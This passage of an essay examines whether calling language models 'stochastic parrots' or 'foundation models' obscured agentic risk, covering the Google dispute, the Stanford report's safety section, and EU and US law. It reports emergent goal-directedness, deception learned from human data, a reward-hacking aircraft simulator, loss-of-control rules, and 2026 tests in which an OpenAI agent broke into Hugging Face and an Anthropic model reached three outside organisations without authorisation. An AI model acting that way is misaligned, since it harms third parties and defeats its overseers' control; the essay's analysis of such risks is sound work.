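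The footnote is also the closest the paper comes to discussing goals. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" accepts there that a system containing a language model can push its output in a particular direction, and denies only that this amounts to meaning something. The footnote doesn't cover how far a system could steer events in that way, or whether doing so might be dangerous.

### The harms in the paper and the one that is absent

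Bender and colleagues then describe the harms that could follow when people read this text or rely on it. A model trained on biased writing will reproduce the bias and may amplify it, for instance by referring to "women doctors" as if doctors were normally men. Some models also produce outright abuse. Readers may be hurt by such text or absorb its bias, and developers may then collect it as training data for the next model. Bias in a model that sorts job applications or search results is harder to notice, because the people affected never see the text.

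Other harms involve people who want to deceive. Extremists could fill a message board with machine-written posts to make a potential recruit think many people share their views. Fluent text can also mislead when nobody intends it to. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. The authors expect better language models to make such errors harder to spot, because a fluent translation gives readers no sign that it is wrong.

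The last item on the list is that people can prompt a model to reveal personal information from its training text. Unlike the other items, this does not depend on anyone mistaking the output for human writing.

The paper's list of risks doesn't include agentic risk. In the paper, only people do harm deliberately, and the other harms come from carelessness or from the text people happened to write. The authors take no position on whether language models could come to pursue goals of their own. This is unsurprising, since they define language models as programs that take in text and usually put out scores or predicted strings. They did take a position on such scenarios in 2023, in reply to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but the 2021 paper can't be cited as having examined the danger and dismissed it.

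The broadest warning in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" comes in its conclusion, which says that applications that aim to mimic humans believably bring a "risk of extreme harms". The paper calls work on "synthetic human behavior" a bright line in ethical AI development, where researchers need to understand and model the effects in advance to block foreseeable harm to society.

People who remember only the parrot tend to forget this serious warning. "Behavior" covers more than text. It would plausibly include a program that books flights, negotiates or runs a company's accounts as a human employee would, and many AI safety researchers would endorse the demand to understand the effects beforehand. But the examples leading up to the passage are stereotyping, extremism and wrongful arrest, and the conclusion locates the danger in people who take a model's output for the words of somebody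 accountable. Reading the passage as a forecast of machines escaping control would therefore be a stretch. It does show that the authors saw the imitation of people as the dangerous part, not as a reason for reassurance.

### The dispute at Google

Most people heard of the paper before they could read it. It began as a private conversation on Twitter between Bender and Gebru, who then co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. McMillan-Major, Mitchell and three more Google researchers joined them, and the seven submitted the paper by the conference's deadline of 7 October 2020. According to Bender, Google's internal review had cleared it before submission.

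In late November Google told Gebru to retract the paper or remove its employees' names from it. She objected and asked what was wrong with it. On 2 December she announced that the company had fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that she had threatened to resign unless Google met certain conditions, which it had declined to do. Gebru said she had asked to negotiate a leaving date after her holiday.

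Dean also said that the authors had given Google only a day to review the paper and had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. MIT Technology Review obtained the draft from Bender and found that it had 128 references and discussed some work of this kind, though the authors considered those efforts insufficient. More than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people signed a letter of protest.

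The conference accepted the paper on 22 December, and the final version was due on 22 January 2021. Google still would not let its employees appear as authors, so the paper no longer listed Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, and it listed Mitchell under her pseudonym.

Google fired Mitchell on 19 February. She had been locked out of her corporate email for weeks. Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) cites a source who linked this to her searching company correspondence for evidence that Gebru had suffered discrimination. Google said, as quoted in Engadget's *Google has fired another AI ethics leader*, that she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, partly by removing confidential documents.

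The affair gave an academic survey a very large audience. Tech Brew's *Emily M. Bender Talks Large Language Models and the Future of AI* (2021) reports that searches for "large language models" rose sharply the week after Gebru's departure. Dean's stated objections concerned energy and bias, and the wider debate was about whether a company can be trusted to study the ethics of its own products. Little of the debate was about whether a language model could have goals.

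### Goldberg's criticism

The most useful early criticism came from the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg, who agreed with most of the paper and had also worked on the proof about hidden numbers and meaning described earlier. In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, published on 23 January 2021, Goldberg (2021) recommended reading the paper, but he thought that it attacked the wrong target and presented one side of a political question as if there were no other.

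Goldberg argued that the paper was wrong to focus on size, because none of the concerns it raised is specific to big models. A small model can waste energy, and Switch-C, the largest model the paper listed, was more efficient to run than some smaller ones. A small model trained on bad text will be just as racist as a big one, and it is also a stochastic parrot. He feared that asking whether language models can be "too big" would lead the public to think that small ones are safe.

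Gebru replied on social media that the size of a model includes the size of its training data, as the paper's introduction states. Goldberg answered that this doesn't help much, because the paper shows only that a large quantity of text doesn't guarantee diversity, not that a large quantity is bad.

The paper has answers to some of these objections. If nobody can check what is in a data set, and data sets become harder to check as they grow, then size matters and the documentation rule follows. Goldberg also overstated his case when he wrote that none of the concerns is about model size, since the paper cites a finding that larger models are easier to mine for personal information. A reader replied to Goldberg that people could probably work out how a model with 100 parameters functions, however it was built, which is not true of GPT-3.

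But Goldberg is right about bias and meaning. The argument from form applies to models of any size, so it is not a reason to prefer small ones, and it fits awkwardly into a paper subtitled "Can Language Models Be Too Big?"

Goldberg's political objection was to the paper's view that models should reflect the world as it should be. He thought it at least as reasonable to want a model that reflects language as people use it. A model trained without slurs cannot recognise them, which makes it useless for detecting abuse. Historians and sociologists may want a model that preserves all the prejudices in a body of text. Where slurs are unwelcome, developers could block them in the finished product without changing the language model.

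Several readers objected that the paper makes no such demand. Its section on harms mostly describes the risks that arise if a model produces this kind of text and people read it. Goldberg accepted in an update that someone could read it this way, and said that the disagreement would then mostly disappear. The paper is also more open about politics than he acknowledges. It calls any attempt to build contested social definitions into software "necessarily political", including when developers choose to keep things as they are. But it does not discuss cases in which somebody would want the biased model.

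"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" could also have said more about the weaknesses of its remedy, small and carefully chosen data sets. Another reader pointed out that such data sets tend to leave out small groups. A German credit data set with 1,000 entries will contain few or none of the country's 60,000 Sorbs, a Slavic minority. Choosing text by hand may also replace the prejudices of the web with those of the researcher.

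Goldberg, the paper's best-informed critic, took it for granted that language models are stochastic parrots. In early 2021, neither he nor the paper was arguing about agentic risk.

### What the authors say the phrase means now

By 2026 people were using "stochastic parrot" for every kind of AI product, and two of the paper's authors published clarifications. In March, Mitchell argued that the phrase applies to language models, not to AI in general or to the whole systems that companies build around those models.

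The original text supports her. Bender and colleagues define a language model as a system trained to predict strings, and footnote 22 treats a larger system with a model inside it as a separate case. Salvaggio doubts that the difference matters much for meaning. A chatbot with access to a railway timetable can report correctly whether a train has left, but the timetable reaches the model as more text, and the model responds to it as it would to any other prompt. Salvaggio may be right about meaning, but Mitchell's distinction is important for risk, because people can't infer what a system can do from the description of its language model as a parrot. Anyone who concludes that a product is harmless because its model is a "stochastic parrot" is making an argument that the phrase's author does not make.

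In a clarification from May, Bender says that the phrase "stochastic parrots" is a description, not an argument or a testable hypothesis. She had explained it similarly before, in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, as a way to "make vivid the notion that these systems are not understanding".

She is right that the phrase sums up conclusions the authors had argued for elsewhere, and that a metaphor can't be refuted by experiment. But the metaphor expresses a claim that could be wrong, and that the paper also states outright, which is that no language understanding is taking place. The authors wrote that careful manipulation of test data can show this claim to be true. If a model's failure on altered tests is evidence against understanding, then success on them must be at least some evidence for it.

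Bender could reply that the claim follows from Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, so no test score could overturn it. That reply would be consistent, at least for systems trained only on text. But then the altered tests would have been irrelevant to the claim in 2021 too.

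## What does "foundation model" mean, and did the term leave goals out?

The term "foundation model" describes how people use a model and implies nothing about understanding, which Bommasani and colleagues treated as an open question. They defined a foundation model as any model "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Self-supervision means the training exercises come from the data themselves, as in next-token prediction, so nobody has to label anything.

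This definition is very permissive. Self-supervision is usual but optional, there is no minimum size, and the data need not be text. The Stanford report's three examples are BERT, GPT-3 and CLIP, and CLIP learned from images paired with captions. The definition also doesn't mention goals, so a program that had learned to pursue ends nobody wanted would still be a foundation model if its training data were broad and people could adapt it. The definition therefore gives no reason to think that these models are harmless tools, though the image of a foundation may suggest that they are.

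### Choosing the word

Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang, the director of the Stanford centre, explained the choice two months later in Stanford HAI's *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021). The group had chosen the name after several weeks of debate and a tournament between candidates. The group considered "language model" too narrow because it also had images, proteins and other data in mind. "Self-supervised model" described only the training, and "pretrained model" suggested that everything noteworthy happened after the main training. The group also rejected "general-purpose model" and "multi-purpose model", which convey that one model can serve many tasks but not that it is unfinished and needs adapting first.

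Another candidate was "pluripotent model", after the stem cells that can turn into many kinds of tissue. A stem cell develops, whereas a foundation only supports what people build on it. Readers who knew only the name "foundation model" could easily conclude that a model has no purpose of its own.

The Stanford group also meant the word "foundation" as a warning that the models might be unsound. They wrote that poorly constructed foundations are "a recipe for disaster" and that nobody could yet tell whether these were trustworthy.

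### Emergence and homogenization

Bommasani and colleagues summarise the importance of foundation models in two words. The first is "emergence", meaning that a system's behaviour arises from training without anyone building it in. In the machine learning of the 1990s, programmers stopped writing out how to do a task and let an algorithm infer the method from examples, though for harder tasks experts still chose which features of the data it used. From about 2010, deep networks learned the features too, from raw data such as pixels. GPT-3 then turned out to have an ability, in-context learning, that nobody had specifically trained it for or expected.

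Their other word is "homogenization", the spread of the same methods across many applications. Developers in the 1990s used one learning algorithm for many tasks, and later developers used one network design. By 2021 they were sharing the model itself, and almost all of the best language-processing systems were adapted from a few models such as BERT and T5. An improvement to one of these models can quickly benefit everything built on it, and its flaws spread the same way.

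When researchers gave GPT-3 unfinished sentences that mentioned Muslims, for example, more than 60% of its continuations contained violent language, according to Tech Brew's *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021). Suppose three firms build products by writing instructions for GPT-3. One product summarises news, another answers customers' letters, and the third helps schoolchildren write stories.

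None of the firms has changed the model's parameters, so all three products contain the same association between Muslims and violence. It would show up as a slanted summary in one product, a suspicious reply to a customer in another and a predictable villain in the third. Each firm might notice a few odd outputs and assume the problem was limited to its own product. None could trace the problem to its source, because OpenAI had not released the model and customers could only send it text and receive text back. If the firms had trained separate models on their own data, their products would also have had flaws, but probably not the same one.

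Bommasani and colleagues write that adapted models "blindly" inherit any flaw. This is too strong, because further training can remove some flaws. Marcus and Davis (2021), in *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, report the linguist Allyson Ettinger's finding that BERT completed both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a" with "bird". A hospital that trained BERT further on thousands of labelled notes, many containing phrases like "no sign of infection", would probably teach it to take account of "no" in such notes. A firm whose examples seldom depended on negation would leave the flaw in place. Developers can also add filters, but only for problems they know about. Emergence makes problems harder to find, because no design document lists the behaviours to check.

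### Who supplies the purpose?

Bommasani and colleagues describe a foundation model as one component in a chain of five stages. People create data, curators select some of it, and developers train a model on the selection, adapt it to a task and deploy the result. Different organisations may be responsible for different stages.

In this account, training produces a model with many possible uses, and the system gets its particular purpose afterwards, during adaptation. At that stage, someone decides that it will summarise documents or answer medical questions, and may add other software, such as a filter for abusive language or a database for checking its answers. Deploying the system is a further decision, since a model can also stay in the laboratory for research. The report's summary of its chapter on adaptation calls foundation models "intermediary assets" that people generally shouldn't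 use directly.

The report therefore recommends asking separately at each stage whether a model is ethical, and documenting models with something like the data sheets that manufacturers supply for metals and plastics. This compares a model to a material such as steel, which has properties that an engineer needs to know but no purpose of its own.

This account of responsibility is sensible, since a company that deploys a biased hiring program should not be able to blame the model it bought. But it omits one source of purposes, the data. Bommasani and colleagues themselves note that people create all data for some purpose. For example, people write advertisements to sell things and begging letters to get money. In discussing the chain, Bommasani and colleagues treat these purposes as important because of the rights of the people who wrote the text. In the section on AI safety, they consider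 whether a model might learn from these purposes.

### Section 4.9

Alex Tamkin, Geoff Keeling, Jack Ryan and Sydney von Arx wrote section 4.9, "AI safety and alignment". They begin with reinforcement learning, the traditional focus of the field, and the danger that a system will find an unforeseen way to obtain its reward. In one of their examples, a program for landing aircraft got a perfect score by applying large forces that exploited a flaw in the simulator.

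They then argue that a system doesn't need this kind of training to behave in a goal-directed way. People can use a model trained only on next-token prediction for goal-directed tasks, and goal-directed behaviour "may emerge despite not being explicitly optimized for". Their explanation starts from persuasive text. In a tenant's letter trying to recover a deposit, for example, the next words depend on what the tenant wants, what the landlord has already refused and which arguments are left. A model that tracks these things will predict the letter better, so training favours tracking them. Training on many such texts may give the model a general ability to argue towards a goal, which a suitable prompt could bring out.

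The same could happen with other data. If a robot learned to imitate people from videos that included boxing matches, it might try to punch its operator.

This explanation is plausible, and it does not depend on whether the model understands the letter in Bender and Koller's sense. But it is an argument about what training could produce, with no experiment showing that training did produce it. Even if the explanation is right, a model with the ability to argue for whichever person the prompt describes may still lack any aim that lasts from one prompt to the next.

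Tamkin and his co-authors also discuss a more deliberate method, the Decision Transformer, which uses prediction to produce behaviour that earns a high reward. The training data are records of a system acting in some environment. Each record begins with the total reward R that the system went on to receive, followed by the situations s and actions a in order:

R, s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …

The model learns to predict these sequences much as a language model learns to predict text. An operator writes a high value for R at the start, and the model continues with actions that usually go with a high reward. If the recorded reward is a poor measure of what the designers wanted, the operator is asking for behaviour that exploits the difference, as in the aircraft simulator. Much of the reassurance about language models rested on a distinction between prediction and reinforcement learning that this method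 had already blurred by 2021.

According to the section, models may learn deception from human data, which contain plenty of it. Future developers might also train models through self-play, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo, or put many of them together in a rich simulated world, where success could depend on misdirection and strategic planning. People would then have to supervise systems whose work they could not easily judge, such as a model that proposes untried chemical reactions.

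Tamkin and his co-authors are just as cautious about saying what models can't do. GPT-3 was much better at addition when the numbers contained commas, so a model may fail a test only because the testers chose the wrong prompt. Because nobody can try every wording, it is hard to be sure that any task is beyond a model. This applies to many of the failures that people cited in 2021 as evidence that language models were harmless.

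### Two routes to catastrophe

The section ends with two ways in which future foundation models might contribute to a catastrophe. One is a failure that affects many systems at once because they share a model. Suppose that a power company uses one program to control its equipment and another to catch the controller's mistakes, and that each misses one dangerous situation in a hundred. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same situation about once in 10,000 cases:

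0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

If both programs are adaptations of one model and inherit the same blind spot, they may miss exactly the same situations. The figure then goes back to one in a hundred, and the company has paid for a safeguard that adds nothing. Homogenization is most dangerous in cases like this, and the danger doesn't depend on the model having goals.

The other route is pursuing misspecified goals. A government or company might use models that nobody can interpret to maximise something easy to measure, such as GDP or profit, and cause environmental or geopolitical harm in the process. Recommender systems that harm their users by maximising engagement are a small present-day example.

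Although the preceding pages discuss emergent goals and deception, neither route to catastrophe involves a model that acquires its own goal and pursues it against people's wishes. The correlated failure is a malfunction, and in the other route people choose the bad goal. The section says there are "at least" two routes, so it doesn't exclude a third. But a reader who went straight to the part about catastrophe would find accidents and bad management, and very little about agentic risk.

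Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, noticed a similar gap. In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021), he praised the report for identifying emergence and homogenization but complained that it had not taken them to their logical conclusions. He used "emergence" more strictly, to mean a qualitative change that comes from increasing some quantity, as when ice melts. For example, GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic had appeared with a thirtyfold increase in model size.

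Steinhardt argued that if abilities can arrive this suddenly, dangerous ones can too. He expected models to become deceptive as they got better at planning and learned more about their circumstances. He expected this particularly because developers were increasingly training models on human ratings, which a model can raise by misleading the raters. Homogenization would slow the response, because a model is hard to replace once a great deal depends on it. His forecast went further towards agentic risk than the section he was commenting on.

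### How much of the report is about goals?

Section 4.9 takes up fewer than four of the roughly 160 pages before the references, and the abstract does not mention AI safety. Bommasani and colleagues covered 26 topics and gave the models' economic effects and legal questions only about three pages each, so the section's length is less significant than it looks. But the chapters on society, which cover topics such as inequity, misuse and the environment, together take up more than thirty pages. A reader could learn a lot from the report about the harm people do with models and hardly notice the discussion of models with goals.

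Elsewhere the report treats goal-directedness as something to aim for. In the section on training, Tamkin asks whether developers could train a foundation model to "understand and reliably carry out goals in a complex world," and calls this an interesting avenue for research. He distinguishes this from adapting a finished model with reinforcement learning, because the foundation model itself would be goal-directed from the beginning.

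The report therefore doesn't support the inference that a foundation model has no goals until somebody builds on it. Its definition allows for goals, one section explains how they might arise by accident, and another suggests training for them on purpose. The inference comes from the name and the picture of the five stages, which are much better known than page 115.

### "Castles in the air"

Many critics in 2021 thought the name promised too much, and the best-known objections had nothing to do with goals. At the centre's first workshop, in August, Jitendra Malik, a computer vision expert at Berkeley, called the models "castles in the air" and said they had no foundations whatsoever.

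Malik's written comments were milder. In *Response on "Foundation Models"* (2021), he welcomed the idea of training one big model and then adapting it, which his own group had done for object detection in 2014. He objected to the suggestion that large language models could be a template for all AI research, though he acknowledged that the Stanford group might not have meant to go that far. Malik holds that intelligence develops when an agent senses and acts on its surroundings, much as a baby does. He considered language models ungrounded because they had no such contact with the world.

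In reply, Stanford HAI agreed that perception and action matter and pointed to models with some connection to the world. Besides CLIP, it cited MERLOT, which learned from YouTube videos with transcribed speech, and PIGLeT, which joined a language model to a neural network that models physical events. These examples are a good answer to the charge that foundation models must be models of text, but a weaker answer to Malik, because learning from videos doesn't involve acting in the world.

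He regarded it as a defect that the models did not act, and the obvious way to fix that is to let them act. His objection is therefore awkward for anyone who found the models' limits comforting.

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis focused on reliability, arguing that a foundation, in ordinary use, is something builders can depend on. A programmer writing a web browser can assume that the operating system will store and retrieve files almost perfectly. GPT-3 was not nearly as reliable. When they described a thirsty person who had added a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, GPT-3 continued that the person drank it and was now dead. Marcus and Davis also quoted the Stanford group's admission that it did not understand the quality of the foundation, and asked why anyone would then call it one.

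Liang answered, as quoted by Tech Brew, that calling something a foundation doesn't make it a good one, and that "they are shaky foundations". Stanford HAI added that the group had deliberately avoided "foundational" because it would suggest that the models supplied the basic principles of AI. Liang's answer is consistent with the report, but most readers will still hear "foundation" as praise.

Marcus and Davis also complained that the report relied on "magical thinking" that somebody would eventually solve the problems, neglected what linguists, psychologists and older branches of machine learning already knew, and exaggerated the practical importance of the models so far. Some of their evidence is now out of date. They wrote that foundation models had no natural way to use a database and so could not convert 1,256 Indian rupees into Danish kroner, but developers have since solved this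 by letting models call other programs. Their point about reliability has held up better, and it becomes more important when models can make mistakes in the actions they take as well as in the text they write.

### Did the new name bury the old criticism?

Critics in AI ethics suspected that the new name was meant to hide the models' history. Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told Tech Brew that the models already had a name and that changing it was "an attempt at erasure", because someone who searched for "foundation model" would not find the story of Timnit Gebru's dismissal from Google.

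Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech called the name a brilliant PR stunt because it presupposed that the future of AI would need these models. Emily Bender objected to the same presupposition at the workshop. Participants were discussing how to develop and govern the models, and she asked on Twitter whether "Don't" was a possible answer.

Stanford HAI conceded that the new term might lessen or even erase the history of criticism, and said that people who used it should bring that history up. It argued that the name made the criticism more serious, because a flaw in a foundation affects everything built on it. It also denied that the current path was inevitable. The report cites the parrots paper in its opening paragraph, so it does not hide the earlier criticism. But Whittaker's complaint was about what happens when a term spreads without the document that explains it, which a citation inside that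 document doesn't address.

The same thing happened to the discussion of goals. Whittaker worried that people would forget a history of bias, labour and corporate power, but the pages on emergent goals were just as easy to forget.

### From Stanford to American law

Legislators and officials changed the definition. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which introduced the term "dual-use foundation model". Its first conditions closely follow the Stanford wording. The model must be trained on broad data, generally use self-supervision and apply across a wide range of contexts. The order added that the model must have at least tens of billions of parameters and must perform very well, or be easy to modify to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

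The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks; and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The evader in the last example could be a criminal using a model to hide from the authorities, or the model itself. Either way, the definition now included loss of control, which the earlier definition it descended from did not mention.

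The Stanford group used "unfinished" to mean that a model's effects depend on what others build with it. The officials who drafted the order therefore included words about modification, so that a model would be judged partly by what others could easily turn it into.

Companies developing such models had to tell the government about their training runs, their safety test results and how they protected the models' parameters. Until officials set technical criteria, the duty applied mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

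California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a foundation model by its broad training data, generality and adaptability. The catastrophic risks that large developers must address under the law include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", wording that plainly treats the model as the one acting.

### The European version

The European Parliament used "foundation model" in its June 2023 draft of the EU's AI Act. The final Act, which came into force in August 2024, instead uses "general-purpose AI model", a term close to one the Stanford group had rejected. The Act defines this as a model that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many other systems. Like the Stanford definition, this definition contains nothing about goals.

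Goals appear in the Act's definition of an AI *system*, which works with varying levels of autonomy and "for explicit or implicit objectives". A model becomes a system when somebody adds components such as a user interface. The Act thus adopts the Stanford picture of the chain from model to system, in which the model has abilities and the system has objectives.

The drafters nevertheless saw that some dangers might come from the model. The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must test these models, protect them against theft, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. One of the Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain it, mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

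The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is much more explicit. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed this voluntary code, which companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. One of the four risks that signatories must always assess is loss of control, meaning "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes listed include deception, power-seeking and a model's resistance to having its goals changed. Providers must consider a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, along with its access to tools and the amount of human oversight.

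The code requires companies to look for these problems but doesn't claim that current models have them. Still, the largest developers now have to assess problems that took up a few speculative paragraphs in the Stanford report four years earlier.

### Do these rules reach agents?

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. Under its definitions, an agent is usually a system, made up of a model and the scaffold that carries out the actions the model specifies. The law can therefore apply to an agent in several ways, with different deadlines.

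| Route | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on the underlying model | Risk assessment and incident reports for the most powerful models | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Transparency | Telling users that they are dealing with AI | In force since August 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | Stricter controls on the whole system | Postponed to December 2027 |

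Duties on general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce them until a year later, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The duties on general-purpose models were not delayed.

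An agent that screens job applicants will therefore not face the high-risk rules for another year. A coding agent that runs commands on a company's servers doesn't fall under any listed use, so the main legal check on it is the risk assessment of its underlying model.

The amendment also gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for supervising a system when the same company makes both the system and the model it is built on, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. This suits the leading developers' agents, because one regulator can examine the model and the scaffold together. If a start-up builds an agent on another company's model, responsibility is divided.

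The AI Office is small for this job. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began. The Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The first serious test of the rules concerns agents. During tests in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026) recounts in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but that the Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Office has been asking developers, among other things, whether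 their models run in environments they can't break out of.

Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could begin that month or in January and lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission itself said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

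It isn't clear that the Act applies. It exempts research activities, and lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The exemption rests on the same assumption as the Stanford chain. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that a system has its direct social impact when somebody deploys it, and they saw value in letting researchers study models that were unfit for release. That is reasonable if a model under test can affect only the people testing it, but OpenAI's test affected Hugging Face, which was not taking part.

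## Does a model that understands nothing also have no goals?

The reassurance that readers took from the word "parrot" depends on an argument that people seldom write out in full. It goes like this:

1. A language model only predicts text.
2. A system that only predicts text has no understanding and no intentions.
3. Nothing can have goals without understanding or intentions.
4. So a language model has no goals.
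5. So a language model cannot pursue anything against people's wishes.

Neither the parrots paper nor the Stanford report makes this argument, but the philosopher John Searle made a similar one before either was published. In a 2014 review of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of AI far beyond human ability, Searle dismissed the idea of computers rising up and killing people, because such machines would have "no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He accepted that only behaviour matters when a computer just has to fly a plane or win at chess. But he thought a malicious machine would be dangerous only if its malice were real, and that real malice requires consciousness.

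The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, replied that Searle had this backwards. A self-driving car can kill someone without hating anybody, which is why Google had worked so hard to make its cars safe. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* likewise treats malice as a distraction, since people building a hydroelectric dam can destroy an ants' nest without hating the ants. Searle's argument is a good reason not to fear an evil machine, but it doesn't rule out harm from a capable machine with the wrong aim.

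The dispute about form and meaning is about step 2. Even if step 2 is true, the argument fails, because "goals" has to mean one thing in step 3 and another in step 5. If a goal is something a system intends, step 3 is true almost by definition, but step 5 doesn't follow, because a system with no intentions might still steer events towards a bad outcome. If a goal is any outcome that a system's behaviour keeps steering towards when circumstances change, step 5 is much more plausible, but step 3 is false, with a chess engine as a counterexample.

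### The chess engine

A typical chess engine scores the positions that its possible moves and the replies to them could lead to, then plays the move that scores best against its opponent's strongest replies. It understands no language and doesn't know that it is playing a person. Yet if its opponent blocks an attack on one side of the board, it will attack somewhere else, so the opponent should assume that it is trying to win.

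In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used a chess computer to work out when it makes sense to talk about a system as having goals. He described three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, people use the laws of nature, as when they predict that an unplugged computer won't respond. From the design stance, they rely on how the system is supposed to work, as when they expect a typewriter's bell to ring near the margin. From the intentional stance, they assume that the system has certain information and goals, and work out what the most rational action would be.

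Dennett thought the intentional stance was the only practical way to predict the best chess computers of 1971, which had become too complex even for their designers to follow. More generally, he expected it to work when a system is probably well designed for some end and the other two stances are impractical. These conditions keep talk of goals from applying to everything. A thermostat steers towards an outcome, but anyone who knows how it works can predict it without mentioning desires.

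He did not claim that the computer really wants to win. People can call what they ascribe to it "beliefs" or "belief-analogues" without changing their predictions. They can also refuse to take the intentional stance and "accept its checkmates". Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, are right to warn that the usefulness of intentional language is no evidence that a system has intentions, though knowing this does not help someone who is losing to the engine.

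The chess engine doesn't show that language models have goals. Its programmers gave it an explicit goal, and its efforts stay on the board, so it will never try to distract its opponent or bribe the arbiter. What it does provide is a clear case in which four things come apart that people often run together when they discuss language models:

- **Intentions.** The engine has none, at least in the sense that Searle had in mind.
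- **Goal-directed behaviour.** It has this within the game, because it finds new routes to a win when its opponent closes off old ones.
- **A training objective.** A traditional engine has none, since programmers wrote its scoring rules by hand. An engine that learns may have an objective such as predicting the moves of human experts.
- **The whole system.** An engine that displays its move on a screen can affect very little. The same engine could also control a robot arm or place bets on its own games.

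A model's training objective (predicting text), its intentions, and what a whole system can do in the world are separate matters, and facts about one don't settle the others. The reassuring argument reasons from the objective to intentions, and then to what the system can do.

### "Only" predicting text

Step 1 accurately describes the task on which developers first train a language model, but the word "only" wrongly implies that this task limits what the resulting model can be.

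In another of Dennett's examples, a mouse sees a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. Natural selection favoured mice that left descendants, but we can predict that this mouse will go towards the cheese and away from the cat without mentioning descendants. A process can therefore shape a system by one standard and produce behaviour that steers towards something else. The loss formula for a language model refers only to tokens, but this doesn't tell us whether the trained model has goals. The Stanford report's section on AI safety gave a reason to think that prediction could produce goal-directed behaviour, but no experiment.

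Philosophers have also objected to the claim that language models only predict the next token. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, accept that engineers build the models through next-token prediction but think that this description understates what they do. Users want jokes and advice, and would not be satisfied with just any next token. This is true, but it mainly concerns what people use the models for, and does little to show what a model might do that nobody wants.

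The psychologist Zhicheng Lin makes a more useful objection in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). Lin treats "stochastic parrot" as a reasonable shorthand that became a folk theory once people detached it from the original paper. The concerns behind the phrase, such as the lack of grounding and the origin of the training data, do not imply that the training objective limits what a deployed system can do.

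Lin's reason is that developers change a great deal after the first phase of training. They train the model further on instructions and human ratings, which alters the same parameters that hold its knowledge, and then put it in a product with tools. When the model's text specifies a database query, ordinary software runs the query and adds the result to the model's next input. Each call still predicts text, but the loop as a whole chooses actions, receives the results and chooses again.

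One of Lin's examples is GeneGPT, which gave a language model access to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The surrounding system can also fail to use a model's ability. In a 2024 trial, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher at diagnosis than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. In a later trial, the doctors and the AI assessed each case separately before the AI combined their assessments. These doctors were between 82% and 85% accurate, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources.

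These results concern competence, which Lin distinguishes from agency. Lin denies that language models have unified beliefs or intentions, and wants people to use such words only for carefully specified functions. On governance, Lin writes that the parrot view understates risks from unreliability, scale and misuse, none of which is an agentic risk. Lin therefore rejects the "only" in step 1 without claiming that anything in these systems has goals.

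### Twenty blocked steps

Understanding matters little once a text predictor can act. Suppose, for example, that a company uses a language model to move its records to a new server. A scaffold gives the model a description of the job, runs each command the model writes and adds the result to the model's input. Sometimes a command fails because the account lacks permission, and the model is supposed to stop and ask the administrator.

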